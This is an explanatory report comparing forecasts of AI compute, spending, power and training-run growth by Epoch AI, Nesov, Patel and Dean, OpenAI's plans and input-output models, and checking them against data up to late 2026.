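In its 2025 essay on lead times, Epoch AI predicts that growth will slow even without physical obstacles, because investors will not pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once when the cost is enormous and the returns are unknown. Epoch AI expects them to pay for one expansion, see what the resulting products earn, and only then decide on the next. It doubts the result of an economic model called GATE, which implies that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI immediately. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

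How long they must wait depends on what the expansion requires.

| What a lab needs | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a fab | $30 billion | about 2 years |
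| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Most of these estimates come from a few examples. For instance, Meta waited six months for 10,000 extra chips for its research cluster, and a fab upgrade takes about two years because ASML needs 12 to 18 months to deliver its tools. Across the table, lead times grow by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in investment.

OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing about 2.2x a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

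A simplified version of the model shows where the five years come from. In it, OpenAI starts with $15 billion in mid-2025 and multiplies its compute by 2.2 in every round of investment. The first round takes a year. Since 2.2 is about a third of the way from 1 to 10 on a logarithmic scale, each later round takes about a third of a year longer than the one before.

| Round | Length (years) | Compute at the end ($ billions) | Date |
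|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 33 | mid-2026 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 73 | late 2027 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 160 | mid-2029 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 351 | mid-2031 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 773 | late 2033 |

The trillion-dollar cluster then arrives in late 2034. Growth falls from 2.2x to 1.4x a year by the fifth round, although each round is as large as the first in percentage terms.

The date depends on the assumed delay. The essay also mentions a delay of eight months per tenfold increase and describes four months as plausible. In the simplified version, the date would be mid-2033 with an eight-month delay and early 2032 with a four-month delay.

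The new fab accounts for much of the slope, but it is the least convincing row because a lab does not order its own fab. TSMC builds for all its customers, and if it starts early enough, a lab that needs more chips in 2029 will not have to wait four or five years for them. Epoch AI acknowledges other ways around the delay. With better tests of what AI can do, investors might learn what a model is worth before anyone deploys it, and companies can apply for permits before they have the money to build.

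### When spending stops growing

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, bases a forecast on cost instead of time. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on a system that could perform about 7×10^18 operations a second. Nesov expected its Abilene data center to reach 1.1×10^21 in 2026, about 160 times as many, which is growth of

160^(1/4) ≈ 3.55x a year.

Much of that growth comes from spending. The cost of the largest training system has been rising about 2.35x a year, and at that rate would reach $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers $140 billion borderline plausible and $770 billion out of reach unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. If spending stops growing, compute will grow only as chips become more cost-effective, about 1.4x a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase expected between 2022 and 2028 would then take another 22 years.

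A commenter on the essay thought 1.4x was too low and estimated that compute would grow about 1.55x a year, assuming chip production grows 1.3x a year and the chips improve 1.2x. Nesov reached the same figure by assuming spending grows 1.1x a year. Both considered this rate, which is still less than half the earlier one, plausible for 2028 to 2045.

Commenters also asked whether Nvidia would cut its prices once demand stopped growing. Nesov calculated that eliminating its profit margin would be a one-time saving of about three of the 22 years. Another commenter suggested that the slowdown might be worse, because chip companies whose sales have stopped growing may not be able to keep increasing their research budgets, in which case chips would improve by less than 1.4x a year. Nesov agreed this was possible but noted that chips have kept getting more cost-effective for decades, even though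 it was always hard to predict how.

The forecast is conditional. Nesov does not particularly expect AI to stall commercially, but cannot rule it out.

### The labs' share of the world's compute

The largest labs can keep growing for a while even if growth in the world's supply of computing capacity slows, because others use about half of it or more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the labs' capacity at the end of 2025 in H100-equivalents: 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for xAI. Together, the five labs used about 6.1 million, or between 38% and 51% of the 12 to 16 million operating worldwide. The estimates for Google and Meta are especially uncertain because neither company reveals how much of its hardware its lab uses.

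According to Epoch AI, the rest runs many other systems, such as Instagram's recommendation algorithms, image and video generators, biology models, and publicly downloadable models that companies host. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business.

A lab can therefore grow by outbidding other users. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone added about 300,000 H100-equivalents to Anthropic's compute without anyone making a new chip. But in Epoch AI's example, the two leading labs' share of total compute reaches about 80% within five years, and after that they could grow only as fast as the total.

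OpenAI's plans suggest that its growth will slow before then. Its data center capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, so it roughly tripled each year. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors to expect a "low-double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027 and 30 gigawatts by 2030. If it has 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027, it will have grown

(12 ÷ 1.9)^(1/2) ≈ 2.5x a year.

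But going from 12 gigawatts to 30 over the next three years requires growth of only 1.36x a year. If chips' performance per watt improves 1.3x to 1.4x a year, OpenAI's compute would grow about 1.8x to 1.9x a year in the late 2020s, compared with 4x in 2024 and 2025. The plan is also much less ambitious than Altman's public goal of adding a gigawatt every week.

The same memo puts Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and 7 to 8 gigawatts by the end of 2027. OpenAI had a reason to make its rival look small, so the second figure may be too low. If it is right, the two labs together would have about 20 gigawatts by then. The world had roughly 20 gigawatts of AI capacity at the start of 2026 and would have about 100 by the end of 2027 if additions stayed on trend. The two labs' share would rise only from about a sixth to a fifth, leaving them considerable room to keep growing faster than the total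 after 2027.

### How much longer training runs can get

Labs have also increased training compute by running the same chips for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* examines 42 leading language models released since 2020. Their training compute grew 4.8x a year, and longer runs account for about a third of that growth. The compute that the same hardware would have supplied in a full year grew only 3.2x a year across the 19 models for which it could be calculated.

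If training runs cannot last more than a year, growth in training compute should fall from 4.8x to about 3.2x a year once runs reach that length. On current trends they would reach it around March 2029, with a 90% confidence interval from February 2028 to November 2030.

The one-year limit on training runs reflects labs' wish to switch to newer methods. It could well be shorter, since an earlier Epoch AI calculation found that runs should not exceed six months if algorithms, chips and budgets all improve quickly. The forecast made with EPRI also has runs lengthening by only 10% to 20% a year from now on. But if progress slows, labs have less reason to hurry, and longer runs would partly offset a slowdown in chip supply.

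### Two scenarios for spending

In *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, Patel and Dean use a spreadsheet to model two scenarios, without claiming to predict which will happen. In the first, AI investment grows smoothly and then accelerates because AI automates so much work that the economy is growing 30% a year by 2035. The leading company is building a gigawatt a week by 2036, and AI worldwide uses twice as much electricity as the United States generates today. In the second, an "AI winter", investment growth collapses around 2029 and then settles at 5% a year from 2032.

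They also calculate that if spending grew 40% a year from $400 billion in 2025, it would reach about $2 trillion in 2030, enough for roughly 66 gigawatts of data centers that year. A large data center takes about two years to build, so companies would have to plan for that capacity in 2028. If they had planned for 30% growth instead, they would be about 20 gigawatts short.

Two trillion dollars may buy less than Patel and Dean expect. Their figure implies about $30 billion per gigawatt, but Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt data center at $38 billion. At that price, $2 trillion would pay for 53 gigawatts.

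### AI that speeds up its own construction

All these supply limits could loosen if AI and robots did much of the work of building factories, power plants and data centers. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar expect this to happen later and more slowly than AI speeds up research. At first AI would direct human workers, and robots would gradually replace them. They suggest that AI direction alone could raise physical output about tenfold, with better-run organizations contributing about 3x, and more productive workers and a larger manual workforce about 2x each. But the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

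The most detailed estimate of how fast full automation could make the economy grow comes from US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* calculates that a fully automated economy could double in about a year using today's production methods, once it had concentrated on making machines and materials. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* estimates how quickly the present economy could reach that point. Its model divides the economy into 71 sectors, replaces all human labor with robots and AI, keeps people's consumption at today's level, and computes the fastest path to that point.

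Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because both are small parts of the American economy and could take inputs from the rest. Energy is the slowest of the important sectors to double, because it is already large and power plants require a lot of equipment. Its output takes 4.3 years to double with equipment running its usual hours, and 2.4 years if everything runs around the clock. Including construction time raises the second figure to about four years. The next doubling takes roughly half as long.

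So energy production could not double within two years even under very favorable conditions. If full automation arrived at the start of 2027, production would double around 2031, too late to help meet the forecasts for 2030.

The model is probably too pessimistic about data centers in one respect. They use only a small part of the country's electricity, so they could take a larger share without total production doubling. The model is too optimistic about chips because it treats all machinery as one product. An economy that can double its output of ordinary machine tools in months may still need years to make more mirrors for EUV tools.

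AI could help earlier with design, permit applications and scheduling. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 would be enough to run 33 million to 171 million AI agents at once. Their help might shorten planning, but much of the delay in the buildout comes from waiting for factories to produce transformers, turbines and lithography tools.

### The forecasts side by side

The next table lists the forecasts. The 2030 level for the lead-time model comes from the simplified version above, and Nesov's comes from extending the 2028 system by two years at the slower rates.

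| Forecast | Quantity | Growth per year | Level in 2030 | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Largest training run | 4x | 2×10^29 FLOP | Companies will pay for it |
| *AI in 2030* | Largest training run | 4x to 5x | 1,000 times 2025's largest | Current trends continue |
| *AI in 2030* | Installed AI compute | 2.3x | about 64 times 2025's | Current trends continue |
| Epoch AI and EPRI | Power for the largest run | 2.2x to 2.9x | 4 to 16 gigawatts | Suppliers can provide the power |
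| Epoch AI and EPRI | World AI capacity | about 1.6x | over 100 gigawatts | Chip output and spending keep growing |
| Epoch AI, lead times | One lab's compute, in dollars | 2.2x, falling to 1.5x | about $280 billion | Investors wait for results |
| Epoch AI, run length | Largest training run | 4.8x, then 3.2x from about 2029 | none given | Runs last no more than a year |
| Nesov | Speed of the largest training system | 3.55x to 2028, then 1.4x to 1.55x | about 3×10^22 to 3.6×10^22 operations a second | Spending stops growing quickly |
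| OpenAI's plan | OpenAI's capacity | 1.7x on average | 30 gigawatts | OpenAI can raise the money |
| Patel and Dean, 40% growth | AI capital spending | 1.4x | $2 trillion | Demand keeps rising |
| Patel and Dean, AI winter | AI capital spending | collapses around 2029 | none given | AI disappoints investors |
| Input-output model | US energy production | about 1.2x after full automation | not yet doubled | Robots replace all workers |

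Many of these forecasts are compatible. Training runs can grow 4x a year while installed compute grows 2.3x, at least until a single run needs most of the world's chips. The slowdown Nesov predicts begins only after 2028, so a forecaster can accept it and still expect rapid growth until then.

### How they compare with the data so far

| Quantity | Forecast growth per year | Growth so far |
|---|---|---|
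| Installed AI compute | 2.3x | 3x in 2025 |
| AI capital spending | 1.4x | 2.0x in 2026 (planned, five largest buyers) |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 2.2x, then slowing | about 3x |
| Electricity used by AI data centers | 1.6x | 1.5x in 2025 |
| Power of the largest data center | 2.2x to 2.9x (for the largest training run) | 2.3x since mid-2024 |
| Largest known training run | 4x to 5x | none larger since mid-2025 |

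Total supply has grown faster than even optimistic forecasters expected. The 2024 study assumed that AI would have about 30 gigawatts in the United States by 2030. If chip sales stay on trend, the world will have about 50 gigawatts at the end of 2026, and if half of that is American, the United States will pass 30 gigawatts in 2027. The forecast of over 100 gigawatts worldwide also looks low. Even if companies kept adding only as much each year as in 2026, the world would pass 100 gigawatts during 2028.

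Part of the error came from Epoch AI's expectation that American data centers as a whole would grow 15% a year. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) forecasts a rise from 31 gigawatts in 2025 to 66 in 2027, or about 46% a year. However, Goldman expects only 50% to 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year or two to open on time. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI also expected power to run short before chips, but chips have probably been scarcer so far.

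The lead-time model has done worst, at least in the short run. It predicted that growth in a lab's compute would soon fall below 2.2x a year. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple what it spent in 2025. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 data, OpenAI's compute spending is growing 3x a year and Anthropic's 4x. Investors have not waited for results from one funding round before starting the next. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that OpenAI met its 2029 target of 10 gigawatts years early, and contracted 3 of those gigawatts in 90 days. These are mostly contracts for future capacity, and OpenAI also dropped or paused projects in Norway and Britain.

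The model could still be right about the late 2020s, because its longest delays begin when a lab needs new fabs, and no lab has yet invested $300 billion in compute. The slower growth in TSMC's capital spending is also consistent with suppliers waiting for evidence of lasting demand before they build. But investors' caution, which was supposed to slow spending first, has not slowed it.

It is too early to test Nesov's forecast of a slowdown, but one of the arguments for it has already weakened. In the discussion of the essay, Nesov suggested that the leading AI companies might each earn around $100 billion a year if AI did not become much more useful than it was in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together now earn slightly more than that. Patel and Dean's $2 trillion for 2030 has also become easier to reach. Spending would have to grow only 28% a year from the $755 billion that the five largest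 buyers planned for 2026. Analysts still expect spending to level off at a little over half of the $2 trillion.

The growth of individual data centers is weaker evidence for the optimists' view. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the largest, Colossus 2, had about 950 megawatts of computing equipment. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months, but the sites that Epoch AI tracks would raise it only 1.6x a year, to 2.26 gigawatts by May 2028, about half of what the trend implies. In 2025, Nesov guessed that the largest site in 2028 would have about 2 gigawatts, which now looks accurate.

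Some of these sites are also behind earlier forecasts. Epoch AI had expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, but the site's next large expansion is now due in February 2027. Epoch AI had also expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be complete by September 2027, but now expects it to reach 2.26 gigawatts eight months after that. Companies may announce other large sites, but they would have to start building soon to open them by 2028. If the capacity of the largest site then kept growing 1.6x a year, it would reach about 6 gigawatts by mid-2030. That would be enough for a run at the low end of the 4-to-16-gigawatt forecast, but a lab would have to link several sites for a 16-gigawatt run.

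Forecasts of training compute are the hardest to check because labs rarely disclose how much they used. The largest run Epoch AI knows of is still Grok 4's, from mid-2025, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. That was ahead of the 2024 forecast when xAI released the model. If nobody has trained anything larger since, the record would have to grow about 4.5x a year to reach 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030. But labs have much more compute than in 2025, so they have probably done larger runs without disclosing their size.

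Chip supply is unlikely to prevent a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP. Such a run would need about 22 million H100-equivalents, using the 2024 study's conversion. If sales kept growing 2.5x a year, the world would have about 860 million by the end of 2029, and the run would use 2.5% of them, the same share as a leading run in 2025. If sales stayed at their 2026 level, the world would have about 150 million, and the run would use 15% of them.

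That is about the same share of the world's operating compute that OpenAI used for all its work at the end of 2025. Roughly half of OpenAI's compute that year went to serving customers, and most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. With flat sales, a lab could train a model of that size only by taking a much larger share of the world's chips or by giving up much of its other work.
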